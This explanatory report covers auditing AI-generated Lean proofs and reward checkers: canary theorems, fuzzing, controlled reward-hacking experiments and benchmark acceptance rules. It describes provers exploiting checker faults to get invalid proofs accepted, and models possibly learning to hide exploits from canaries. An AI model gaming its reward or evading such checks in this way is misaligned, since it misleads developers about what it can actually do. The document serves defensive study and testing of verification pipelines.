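### Signs that a proof needs reading

| Sign | Example | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| An unused hypothesis | DeepSeek's invalid miniF2F proof never used the fact that the numbers have product 1 | The hypothesis is redundant |
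| Tactics that Lean reports as never executed | Lean listed seven in the same proof | An earlier tactic had already finished the goal |
| An irrelevant concept that keeps appearing | Cardinal numbers in proofs by DeepSeek's 7B model | A harmless habit from training |
| A small model solves what a larger one can't | The 7B model solved some problems that the 671B model did not | Luck, or differences in training |
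| A sudden rise in the pass rate | The surge at step 80 in LongCat-Flash-Prover's training | An easier batch of problems |
| Different verdicts on nearly identical submissions | A check that the developers of a coding model made during training, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) | An overloaded machine |

None of these proves that anything is wrong. When Xu built all of DeepSeek's miniF2F solutions, Lean printed many warnings about unused tactics and variables, but nearly all the proofs were valid. An unused hypothesis is serious when the theorem is false without it. In the miniF2F example, if the numbers didn't need to have product 1, they could all be 0 and their sum would be smaller than *n*, so no valid proof could have ignored that hypothesis.

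A lack of warnings doesn't show that a proof is valid either. DeepSeek's invalid proof of Putnam problem A4 produced none, though a reader could have noticed that it never used the orthogonality condition.

### What random reading can find

Suppose a share *q* of the accepted proofs in a long stream is invalid, and someone reads *n* accepted proofs chosen at random. If the reader recognizes every invalid proof, the probability of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

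| Share of accepted proofs that are invalid | Chance that 50 reviews find one | Reviews needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99.5% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 39% | 299 |
| 1 in 439 | 11% | 1,314 |

The last row uses the rate of invalid proofs in DeepSeek's published miniF2F solutions. That rate is very uncertain, since one invalid proof in 439 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 80 to 1 in 17,000. The table also assumes that readers recognize every invalid proof they review. If they recognize only four out of five, the number of reviews in the last row rises to 1,643.

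At ten minutes each, a person would need 219 hours to review 1,314 proofs. A strict check that takes 20 seconds per proof would check them all in about seven hours on one processor core. Reading randomly chosen proofs is therefore an inefficient way to find a rare fault that the strict check can detect.

Reviewing a random sample of accepted proofs by hand works much better for faults that have already spread than for rare ones. In the August 2026 axiom audit, 19 of the 44 PutnamBench problems that the longest tree search seemed to solve had invalid proofs, so reading five at random would have had about a 95% chance of exposing the problem. Reviewers can also notice faults that no existing check covers. But 50 clean reviews rule out only fault rates above about 6%, so they provide almost no evidence about a fault as rare as the one in DeepSeek's miniF2F solutions.

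### Canary theorems and negation pairs

A canary theorem is a false statement that developers plant among the training problems. Since it has no valid proof, any accepted proof exposes a fault in the checker. GasStationManager proposed the idea in May 2025, after DeepSeek's invalid proofs were discovered. In a variant, developers plant a statement and its negation, and an alarm is raised if the checker accepts proofs of both. This works even when nobody knows which is true.

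The negation has to cover the whole statement. If a theorem is that certain hypotheses imply a conclusion, its negation is that in some case the hypotheses hold and the conclusion fails. If developers instead keep the hypotheses and negate only the conclusion, both versions have valid proofs whenever the hypotheses contradict each other. The alarm is then caused by a badly written problem, not by a fault in the checker.

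Rute objected that a language model may not try to prove something blatantly false, though it might attempt a statement that is less obviously false. Good canaries should therefore look like ordinary problems. One way to make them is to delete a necessary hypothesis from a real problem, such as the orthogonality condition in Putnam A4, and confirm that the resulting statement is false by proving its negation with a strict checker.

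Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave 20 unprovable benchmark statements to DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B, and neither model solved any. This was in effect a small canary test, though they ran it for another purpose. DeepSeek's model had exploited a fault elsewhere, so solving none of 20 canaries is weak evidence that a model has no exploit.

Canaries are also slow to catch rare exploits. Suppose a batch of 256 theorems includes one canary, and the model attempts each theorem 32 times. If one attempt in 10,000 triggers a fault, the canary has a 0.3% chance of revealing it in a given iteration, while the chance that the fault appears somewhere in the batch is 56%. The canary would need 936 iterations to have a 95% chance of revealing the fault. Once the model uses the exploit in one attempt out of ten, the canary has a 97% chance of revealing it in a single iteration.

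GasStationManager also worried that if developers throw away the models that canaries catch, the remaining ones may have "evolved" to avoid the traps. He didn't know whether this was realistic, and nobody in the discussion had tested it.

The risk depends on what the developers do with a hit, meaning an accepted proof of a canary. Under GRPO, they can give every attempt at a canary a reward of 0, so that the group has no effect on training. Penalizing hits is riskier, because the model could learn to use its exploit only on statements that look true. Developers also apply selection pressure if they train several models and keep whichever one triggers no alarms. It is safer to treat a hit as a sign of a bug in the checker, fix the bug, and resume training from a model saved before the exploit appeared. Developers can then test the final model on a second set of canaries that played no part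 in these decisions.

### Fuzzing the checker before training

A canary works only if the model attempts it. Developers can test the checker without relying on the model by sending it bad answers themselves. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applied fuzzing, which tests software with large numbers of generated inputs, to programs that compute training rewards.

Ray wrote deliberately faulty checkers for arithmetic answers, JSON tool calls and short programs, and paired each with a stricter version. A generator produced wrong answers of known kinds, such as a response that mentions the right number but gives a different final answer. Ray ran both checkers on every case, and the cases that only the faulty one accepted pointed to what needed fixing.

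| Task | Wrong answers the faulty checker accepted | Most useful repair |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 83.2% | Require a marked final answer |
| Tool calls | 86.9% | Check the values of the arguments |
| Short programs | 55.7% | Ignore printed output and add hidden tests |

The strict versions accepted none of the wrong answers. These rates mostly reflect the bugs Ray planted, so they are not estimates for real pipelines. The small amount of searching needed to find an exploit is more telling. A program that received only the rewards and drew from a fixed set of answer templates found an exploit within two attempts in 94 of 100 arithmetic trials. In another test, a search that kept and varied high-scoring templates reached an average reward of 0.967, but the strict checker accepted only 15.4% of its answers.

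Ray also tested existing software. The widely available tool math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, all of them partial answers that mentioned the right value without stating it as the final answer. A JSON validator rejected all 80 bad tool calls, but only because it couldn't parse any of them, so its perfect score doesn't show whether it can tell good calls from bad ones.

None of these experiments used Lean, so their rates don't carry over to it, but the same method can be used there, with SafeVerify or comparator as the strict check to compare with the fast one. The test files should cover each way a false accept can happen: a missing theorem, an altered statement, an invented axiom, a declaration that never went through the kernel, and interference with the checking process. Each file should come with the expected reason for rejection. Otherwise a test can pass because Mathlib failed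 to load, much as the JSON validator scored perfectly without reading anything. Comparing two checkers can't reveal a fault they share, so finding kernel faults requires a second kernel or a dedicated search like Selsam's.

#### Predicting what a faulty checker will do to training

A checker's error rate alone isn't enough to predict the damage. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained models of about 4 billion parameters to explain the decisions of access-control policies, a task in which a program can score each explanation exactly. They then trained the same kind of model with several flawed checkers. Before each run, they measured the checker's selection error (the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations) and whether it tended to score too high or too low.

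One checker didn't penalize irrelevant reasons, and its selection error was 0.208. The model trained with it learned to pad its explanations. By the end of training, the average score from the checker was 0.940, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Another checker scored only the final decision, which the model nearly always got right. Almost every answer therefore earned full marks, and the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps.

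Padding of this kind isn't possible with Lean's yes-or-no reward, but a false accept is still an error in the model's favour, and errors in that direction led to exploitation here. A fuzzing report for a Lean checker should therefore count false accepts and false rejects separately rather than combining them into one accuracy figure.

### A controlled experiment on rewarding wrong answers

Developers can rarely compare a model trained with a faulty checker against an otherwise identical one trained with a better checker. Zhang made this comparison for programming problems in July 2026 (*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*), after preregistering the main hypotheses and analysis.

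The problems came from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each, so few that many wrong programs pass. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 250 problems, rewarding it for passing either these original tests or a larger set of about 105 per problem. Each version ran five times, for 400 steps.

The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points but did little measurable harm to the model's ability. On problems outside the training set, the model trained with the larger test set scored 0.20 points higher than the one trained with the weak tests. The upper limit of the confidence interval was 0.75 points, below the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set beforehand.

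Exploitation didn't grow during training either, nor did it grow in longer runs of 800 steps with two other small models, although the test could have missed a moderate increase for one of them. The untrained models already wrote most of the same characteristic wrong answers. Zhang concludes that training selected existing mistakes rather than teaching new ones.

A test that took little compute predicted before training where the false accepts would occur. Zhang drew 16 answers per problem from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the larger set. The ranking of problems by this measure had a correlation of 0.80 with their share of false accepts during training. Repairing the tests for just 18 of the 250 problems would have removed about half of the false accepts.

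Deciding which accepted programs were actually wrong was difficult. In a first sample of 24, eight verdicts depended on defects in the tests. In a second sample, evidence overturned 6 of the 20 "wrong" labels. Zhang then audited all 2,821 programs that had passed the original tests but failed the larger set. Under successive versions of the rules, the share confirmed as wrong fell from 69% to 60% and then to 48%. Auditors of Lean proofs can expect similar difficulty, since a strict checker also rejects some valid proofs, as SafeVerify did with proofs that used private helpers.

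#### Does this carry over to Lean?

The reassuring part of Zhang's results probably doesn't carry over to proofs. Weak tests miss different errors on each problem, so a wrong program that passes one problem's tests is usually useless on others. A fault in a Lean pipeline may let invalid proofs through for many theorems, so the model can learn one trick and reuse it. The surge in LongCat-Flash-Prover's pass rate is direct evidence that exploitation can grow during training on proofs. Provers are also often larger than the models Zhang tested, and they train on harder problems.

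Developers can still test the checker before training by sampling proofs from the starting model, running both the fast and the strict check on them, and fixing any faults the comparison reveals. If they keep those samples, they can later tell whether training taught the model an exploit or only reinforced one it already had. Such samples could have shown whether DeepSeek's 7B model already combined cardinal numbers with `apply?` before reinforcement learning.

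### Language models as proof readers

Developers could also have a language model read the proofs. GasStationManager tried this informally in May 2025 with OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, asking each to check proofs step by step without access to Lean. Both spotted that `apply?` left DeepSeek's miniF2F proof unfinished, but both rejected the valid proof of `mathd_numbertheory_221` because they couldn't follow its chains of tactics. Zhu also found that, in reviewing the invalid proof, o3 had reported type errors that didn't exist and Opus 4 had overlooked a place where the proof used whole-number division instead of real division. The models did better on a few other proofs, but the trial was far too small to measure their accuracy, and both models are now old.

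Zhang ran a larger test in 2026, on programs instead of proofs. The readers had to tell correct programs from wrong ones that had passed the original tests, and they could not run any of them. A reader's score is the chance that it rates a random correct program above a random wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. On programs by the small trained models, GPT-5.6 scored 0.96 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 0.89. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored only 0.62 on its own programs, and MiMo-v2.5-Pro, another large model, scored 0.64 on its own. Their scores were just as low when they read each other's programs. This suggests that mistakes by stronger models are harder to spot, whoever reads them, though the experiment covered only two large models and one set of exercises, and the groups of programs differed in more than their authors.

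For Lean, the closest evidence comes from models that Milikic and colleagues trained to predict Lean's verdicts. When one of the weaker predictors supplied part of the reward, it was accepting 74.1% of invalid proofs by step 250. This is a strong reason not to replace Lean's verdict with a model's judgment in the reward. Using a model to review submissions that have already passed the tests is less risky. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes using a model to examine every submission that passed and giving no reward to those it classed as successful cheating. That makes sense for code, which has no equivalent of the kernel. In Lean, the strict check can do this job more reliably.

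A reader is more useful for choosing which proofs people should look at. Suppose 10 of 4,390 accepted proofs are invalid, and a reader flags nine of them along with 5% of the valid ones. People would then read 228 proofs, nine of them invalid. If they read 228 proofs at random instead, they would have only about a 41% chance of finding at least one invalid proof. GasStationManager also suggested training such a reader with a proper scoring rule, which gives the highest average score when the reader reports the probability it actually assigns to a proof being valid. The strict checker's verdicts could be used to score most of those reports.

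### When the statement is wrong

Some audits find that the proof is valid and the checker works, but the problem itself is faulty. Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for faulty problems in 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 statements in all. Their automatic checkers produced 4,833 findings, mostly warnings about arithmetic. In Lean, dividing by zero gives zero, and so does subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers, so a statement that looks right can mean something else. For 398 findings, the automatic checkers produced a machine-checkable certificate (the body of the paper also gives 399).

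These counts are not error rates. Several of the 13 versions are copies of the same benchmark, so one mistake can be counted many times. Half of the 398 findings concern axioms in one benchmark, ProverBench. If a problem file declares the claim to be proved as an axiom, a solver can "prove" it by citing the axiom, though an axiom whitelist would reject that proof.

Finding other faults takes someone who understands the mathematics. One ProverBench problem swaps two variables in the solution to an equation, a mistake that was already in the informal problem. An earlier CombiBench problem had contradictory hypotheses, which made it trivial to prove. Sometimes a prover exposes such a fault before a person notices it. Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, solved Erdős problem 124 because the formal version was weaker than the question Erdős had meant to ask. A surprisingly short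 proof of a hard problem is therefore a reason to reread the statement.

Wrong statements can raise or lower scores. After the researchers corrected the 20 unprovable statements, DeepSeek's 7B model solved three of them and Kimina's model solved two. Correcting statements that were too weak lowered scores, and the provers they tested did worse on ProofNet#, a corrected version of ProofNet, than on the original benchmark. Since the two effects can cancel out, a plausible total score doesn't show that a benchmark is sound.

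Language models can help screen statements, but they raise many false alarms. On 92 problems, each checked for six kinds of error, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its flags were correct. It was better at noticing missing conditions and wrong definitions than at judging whether a translation into Lean preserved the meaning. The researchers recommend running the automatic checkers first, then a language model, and leaving the final decision to a person.

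In training, a statement that is too weak does limited harm, because the model still learns from a valid proof. An unprovable statement can do more harm, because any accepted proof of it is a false accept, and GRPO reinforces a success most strongly when it is the only one in its group. Developers who don't know that the statement is unprovable are unlikely to notice the error. When a theorem has resisted many attempts, they should have the model try to prove its negation. If the strict check accepts that proof, they can correct the statement or keep it as a labeled canary to detect false accepts.

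## How benchmarks and competitions accept machine proofs

Benchmarks and competitions judge far fewer proofs than a training pipeline does, so they can use a slower check. Comparator takes a median of 96 seconds, which would hold up a training step but hardly matters to someone submitting a single proof. Rejecting a valid proof also does less harm than it would in training, because the entrant can complain, but accepting an invalid one is more embarrassing because the organizers publish it as a result.

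Entrants may control whole files, and some have a reason to cheat. Niels Voss listed earlier cases in Rute's thread on unsolved problems. In November 2024, someone exploited a system that GasStationManager was building to check users' proofs by machine. That may be why GasStationManager wrote SafeVerify. The same month, another user proposed automatic bounties for Lean proofs, and forum members immediately thought of ways to cheat. Carneiro warned that money would encourage people to find and abuse exploits in Lean, which Voss thought might not be a bad thing.

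### Following a proof through lean-eval

lean-eval, the Lean developers' benchmark, collects theorems that are hard to prove in Lean but that Mathlib's definitions can mostly state. According to LeanEval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, they should usually not be open problems, and a solution only has to be correct and pass comparator. It doesn't have to be readable.

Each problem's author writes the statement once, in a trusted file. Software then generates a workspace, which is a folder containing the reference file, the bridge that connects the entrant's theorem to it, comparator's configuration and the build settings. A proof of the starter problem, `two_plus_two`, would go through these steps:

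1. **Writing.** The entrant copies the workspace and edits `Submission.lean`, adding more files under `Submission/` if needed. The proof may use Mathlib and a few other approved libraries.
2. **Local test.** The entrant runs `lake test`, which runs comparator on the entrant's own machine.
3. **Submission.** The entrant signs in through GitHub, names the problem and the model, and gives the exact commit (a saved version of the code) to judge. The service looks up the current revision of the statement itself.
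4. **Archive.** The service stores an encrypted copy of the submission before judging it.
5. **Clean copy.** The service copies only `Submission.lean` and the Lean files under `Submission/` into a fresh workspace.
6. **Verdict.** Comparator checks the result with both the official kernel and nanoda, and the service records whether it passed.

The clean copy is a simple and effective defence. According to LeanEval's *Submit*, the service ignores every other file, including an altered reference file, bridge or build file. It therefore doesn't have to detect harmful edits to those files. This matters because a separate validator, for people who edit the benchmark's repository directly, accepts changes to the bridge even though Lean instructs solvers not to change it.

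The program that starts comparator takes a similar precaution. It first removes the workspace and cache directories from the system's search paths for programs and shared libraries, so the judge won't run a fake program that an entrant has planted there.

Together, these rules assume that the entrant's files may contain anything, including hostile code that runs during compilation, and that the problem authors, the rest of the workspace and the checking tools can be trusted. The sandbox tests in leanprover's security notes fit the same threat model.

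#### Which version of Lean judged the proof

lean-eval supports two versions of Lean, 4.35.0 and a release candidate of 4.36.0, each with its own fixed version of Mathlib. The entrant chooses between them with a one-line file. Automatic builds check that every statement compiles on both, but they don't compare what the statements mean. If a Mathlib definition differs between the two versions, the same text could state slightly different theorems. The service therefore records the version of Lean and the exact commit of the benchmark with each result.

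The version also determines which kernel faults the judge has. In June 2026, Lean's instructions still specified a release candidate of 4.32.0, which predated the repairs of July and August. Archived submissions let the maintainers rerun old proofs when someone finds another kernel fault. The new submission service, which opened in September 2026, keeps its encrypted archives indefinitely, including those of rejected proofs.

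Comparator can't check who wrote a proof. LeanEval's results list the model names that entrants typed into the submission form. A listed result is therefore strong evidence that someone has a valid proof, but the entrant's word is the only evidence that a particular model found it, or that nobody helped.

### PutnamBench, contests and CASC

*PutnamBench* (Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues, 2024) has a much shorter acceptance rule on its website. Results must come with a research paper or preprint describing the general method. The project's main page doesn't specify a checker, a list of permitted axioms or a procedure for rerunning proofs. The maintainers have sometimes done more than the rule requires. For example, George Tsoukalas ran all 49 of DeepSeek's proofs through SafeVerify, but readers can't assume that every leaderboard entry had the same check.

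The score also depends on whether the prover was given the problem's answer. About 60% of Putnam problems ask for an answer as well as a proof. PutnamBench keeps the answer separate from the theorem, so a prover can be given the answer or have to find it, and finding it may be the hardest part.

In some contests, entrants submit a program instead of finished proofs. In one recent contest about algebraic laws, the program is a single Python file that decides whether one law implies another. It must support each "yes" with a Lean proof and each "no" with a finite structure that obeys the first law but not the second. The organizers give entrants the same judge used in the official evaluation, so entrants can find out before the deadline if it rejects valid answers. Entrants can also search the judge for weaknesses, so the organizers can't rely on keeping its checks secret.

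Isolation can also keep a test fair. *Live Lean Triathlon*, by Cao, Qiu and colleagues, describes a benchmark of 110 statements in which AI agents work in separate workspaces with restricted file access and no web search or version-control commands, so that they can't look up existing proofs. The judge compiles each submission within the whole project, then reads errors, warnings and uses of `sorry` from the compiler's output. This method suits proofs spread over several files, but it relies on the kind of messages that failed to expose DeepSeek's invalid proofs. Comparator, which the paper mentions in its introduction, would be a safer final check.

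CASC, the annual competition for automated theorem provers, tests the provers themselves for soundness. Under its long-standing rules, the organizers run the systems on statements that are not theorems before the competition starts. If a system claims to have proved one, its developers have to repair or withdraw it. The organizers can also disqualify a system afterwards if they find a fault that may have affected its results.

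These non-theorems serve the same purpose as canaries, but they test a different part of the process. In CASC, a false claim exposes a fault in the prover. In a Lean contest, a prover's false claims don't affect the results as long as the checker rejects them, so the organizers should use bad proofs to test the checker.

### Who checked the headline results

In December 2025, Axiom Math's AxiomProver solved all 12 problems of that year's Putnam exam in Lean. According to the company's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*, it solved eight by the end of the competition and the other four in the following days. The company published the proofs, which total 11,861 lines, with a command that runs SafeVerify on them, and all 12 passed.

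The SafeVerify check is well documented, but Axiom Math ran it itself. In *AxiomProver solves Putnam 2025*, Zhao (2026) accurately told the Lean forum that the solution "claims to be verified by SafeVerify". GasStationManager, who developed SafeVerify, is also one of the two people listed as leading work on the prover. This is a reason for someone outside the company to run the check too, though not to distrust the proofs, since the proofs and the tool are public. A second kernel would be preferable for that check because AxiomProver used Lean 4.21.0, which predates the kernel repairs of 2026.

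SafeVerify compares each proof with a reference file. The release notes don't specify who wrote those files or whether anyone outside the company compared them with the exam. A mathematician who knows Lean could compare the 12 short statements with the exam fairly quickly, and this would be the most useful outside check because no tool can do it.

The timing is also unclear. The Putnam has two three-hour sessions, one for the A problems and one for the B problems. Axiom Math counts B1 and B5 among those solved by the end, but lists prover times of 270 and 354 minutes for them, both longer than a session. The release notes contain no explanation. The times may add up work done in parallel, or the company's deadline may have been later than the end of the session.

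ByteDance's Seed Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems on the same exam in 9 hours, according to the announcement Zheng (2025) shared on the forum in *Seed Prover 1.5 proves 11 / 12 Putnam 2025 in 9 hours*. Comparing only the scores leaves out that the "12 out of 12" result took several extra days.

| | lean-eval | PutnamBench | AxiomProver's Putnam proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the formal statements? | Contributors, with a review before release | The benchmark's authors, with some corrections from entrants | Not stated |
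| Who runs the check? | The benchmark's own service | No stated rule, though the maintainer reran DeepSeek's proofs | Axiom Math, with a command that others can run |
| Which axioms are allowed? | Those listed in the protected configuration | No stated rule | The three standard ones, under SafeVerify's rules |
| Are the proofs published? | Usually after two months, though some entrants may withhold them | Not as part of the benchmark | Yes |
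| Who reviews the proofs? | Nobody has to read them | No stated rule | Anyone who wants to |

Axiom Math's results on LeanEval were checked externally, unlike those in its Putnam release. The leaderboard showed Axiom Prover in first place with 264 problems solved, and each solution had to pass the benchmark's own run of comparator. The ranking is less reliable than the individual verdicts because the maintainers typically dropped problems that Harmonic's system Aristotle could solve with a single query, which put Aristotle at a disadvantage. The leaderboard page acknowledges this.

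#### Olympiad proofs that needed a human reviewer

Harmonic's formal solutions to problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad used `native_decide`, so a checker that allows only the three standard axioms would have rejected them. Voss recounts that Kim Morrison, an outside reviewer, examined each use by hand and concluded that they were fine, but found them a bit scary because the calculations caused panics, which are runtime errors. Joseph Myers wanted a standard way to state problems and check their solutions, with only those three axioms allowed.

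Replay couldn't have settled that question. But Morrison's conclusion depends on one expert's judgment, and a reader can't repeat the review by running a command.

#### When an entrant corrects the benchmark

Logical Intelligence, another AI company, reported a near-perfect score on PutnamBench. The company's *Aleph prover* describes 28 corrections to the benchmark's statements, about 4% of the Lean problems. The company checked each correction by hand, and PutnamBench's maintainers accepted them all into the official dataset, which gave the new statements some outside scrutiny and improved the benchmark for everyone. But an entrant that proposes a correction has already worked on the problem and benefits if the new version is provable. Publishing the old and new statements side by side would let others judge the changes.

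Logical Intelligence's reported costs generally include failed attempts, but for the corrected problems they exclude attempts made before the correction.

Logical Intelligence claims that Aleph solved 668 of 672 problems (99.4%) and describes the proofs as certified by "an external deterministic Lean compiler". The compiler is external to the model, but the company may have run it itself. Successful compilation also doesn't show that a proof uses only permitted axioms. The number of problems has changed over time (the August 2026 axiom audit used 659), so scores from different dates aren't always percentages of the same set.

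### Proposed standards for unsolved problems

For a competition problem, there is at least an official text and usually a known solution. When someone claims to have solved an open problem in Lean, readers may have neither a trusted formal statement nor a published proof to compare it with. In December 2025, Rute proposed three improvements:

- clear guidance on what the Lean community expects from such a claim
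- thorough testing of comparator before an important result depends on it
- agreed reference files for well-known open problems.

He wanted the reference files to import only Mathlib, so that everyone would have the same clear target. Myers pointed out that this requires adding many more definitions to Mathlib. Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures, a collection of open problems stated in Lean, had more than 4,000 lines of definitions and supporting results that might belong in Mathlib. Each definition also needs enough proved facts to show that it means what its author intended.

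Rute didn't completely rule out extra axioms, since he could imagine a proof that assumes an important earlier theorem because formalizing it would be too hard. But he thought each added axiom made a proof twice as hard to trust. That seems a reasonable rule for research, provided the author presents the result as conditional on the assumption. A benchmark can't use such a flexible rule, because someone would have to decide which assumptions were acceptable.

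Timothy Chow, another participant, suggested treating famous conjectures separately from lemmas in research papers. Many people will examine a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, but a referee may be the only outsider who compares a technical lemma in Lean with the version in the paper. Chow considered the lemma the harder case, even if the author is honest. He also recommended stating what kind of adversary a check is meant to stop, because a government with unlimited resources is a different threat from an AI model that finds subtle bugs.

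Boris Alexeev thought that incorrect formal statements were the biggest problem when nobody is trying to cheat. A case from February 2026 supports his view. Hatfield's benchmark of unsolved conjectures had one verified success, a proof of "Green's Problem 24" that the model Gemini 3 Flash found in 178 seconds. Paul Lezeau pointed out that the model had proved only a trivial upper bound that was already in the literature. The problem collection had wrongly labeled the bound as open research. Hatfield promised to withdraw the claim and remove the problem.

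Comparator could have accepted that proof, because the error was in the label. A claim to have solved an open problem therefore needs both a strict check of the proof and a specialist to confirm that the formal statement is the open question. The speed of the solution was a useful warning sign. Hatfield himself had wondered how such a small model had solved one of Green's problems.

### Publishing proofs without spoiling the benchmark

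Publishing a proof lets outsiders rerun it with a newer kernel, look for hidden assumptions and notice when it is suspiciously short. However, developers may collect it as training data. A later model might then reproduce the proof from memory, which would make its score a weaker measure of its ability to find proofs.

When Tsoukalas announced PutnamBench in July 2024, he said its developers planned not to include proofs, to limit leakage into language models' training data. One small exception is GPT-4o's proof of a problem from 1988, which appears on the project's website. The developers also can't stop entrants from publishing their own solutions.

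Cao and colleagues restrict public release of their benchmark to prevent automated harvesting and plan to add 20 new statements every six months. Adding new problems protects the benchmark for longer than restricting release, because some solutions will eventually leak.

lean-eval recommends delayed publication. Under this option, it releases an accepted proof two calendar months after accepting it. Entrants with a private repository can instead withhold the proof, and the leaderboard marks it as withheld. They can change their minds later and schedule a release, but they can't cancel one once they have scheduled it. Entrants with a public repository have to agree to the release.

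Delayed publication seems the best default for a benchmark that keeps adding problems. A two-month delay gives current entrants some protection, but it doesn't stop the next generation of models from training on the released proofs. Reports on later models should therefore give separate scores for problems with and without published proofs. Withholding proofs permanently is harder to justify for a headline result, because the public has to rely on the organizers' single verdict, and it would be unacceptable for a claimed solution to an open problem. For an exam that has already taken place, such as the 2025 Putnam, immediate publication does little harm, although it makes the problems less useful for testing later models.

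If an entrant withholds a proof, a cryptographic digest offers partial accountability. A digest is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the code. lean-eval records one for each submission. If the organizers publish it with the result, anyone can later check whether a released proof is the one the organizers judged.

### What a result should disclose

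Some benchmarks already label who checked a result. Microsoft's *Submit Your Results*, for a benchmark based on the program-verification tool Verus, uses "Verified" when the maintainers have reproduced a result and "Reported" when the entrant supplied it and the maintainers have checked only its format. Lean leaderboards could adopt the same two labels. Beyond that, a published result should include:

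- **The statement.** The exact formal text, who wrote it, who compared it with the original problem, and any changes made after the first attempt.
- **The task.** Whether the model received the answer, a proof outline or human help, and whether it could search the web or existing proofs.
- **The versions.** The versions of Lean, Mathlib and the benchmark.
- **The check.** The checker's name, version and settings, what it replayed, and which kernels it used.
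- **Who ran it.** The entrant, the organizers or a third party, with any connection between the entrant and the checker's developers.
- **The axioms.** The full list for each proof, with results that depend on `native_decide` counted separately.
- **The effort.** The number of attempts, the cost including failures, and how the entrant measured time. For a live contest, also which solutions came after the deadline.
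- **The denominator.** How many problems the entrant attempted, and which ones it excluded or corrected.
- **The proof.** The complete source files or, if they are not yet public, their digest, who holds them and when they will be released.
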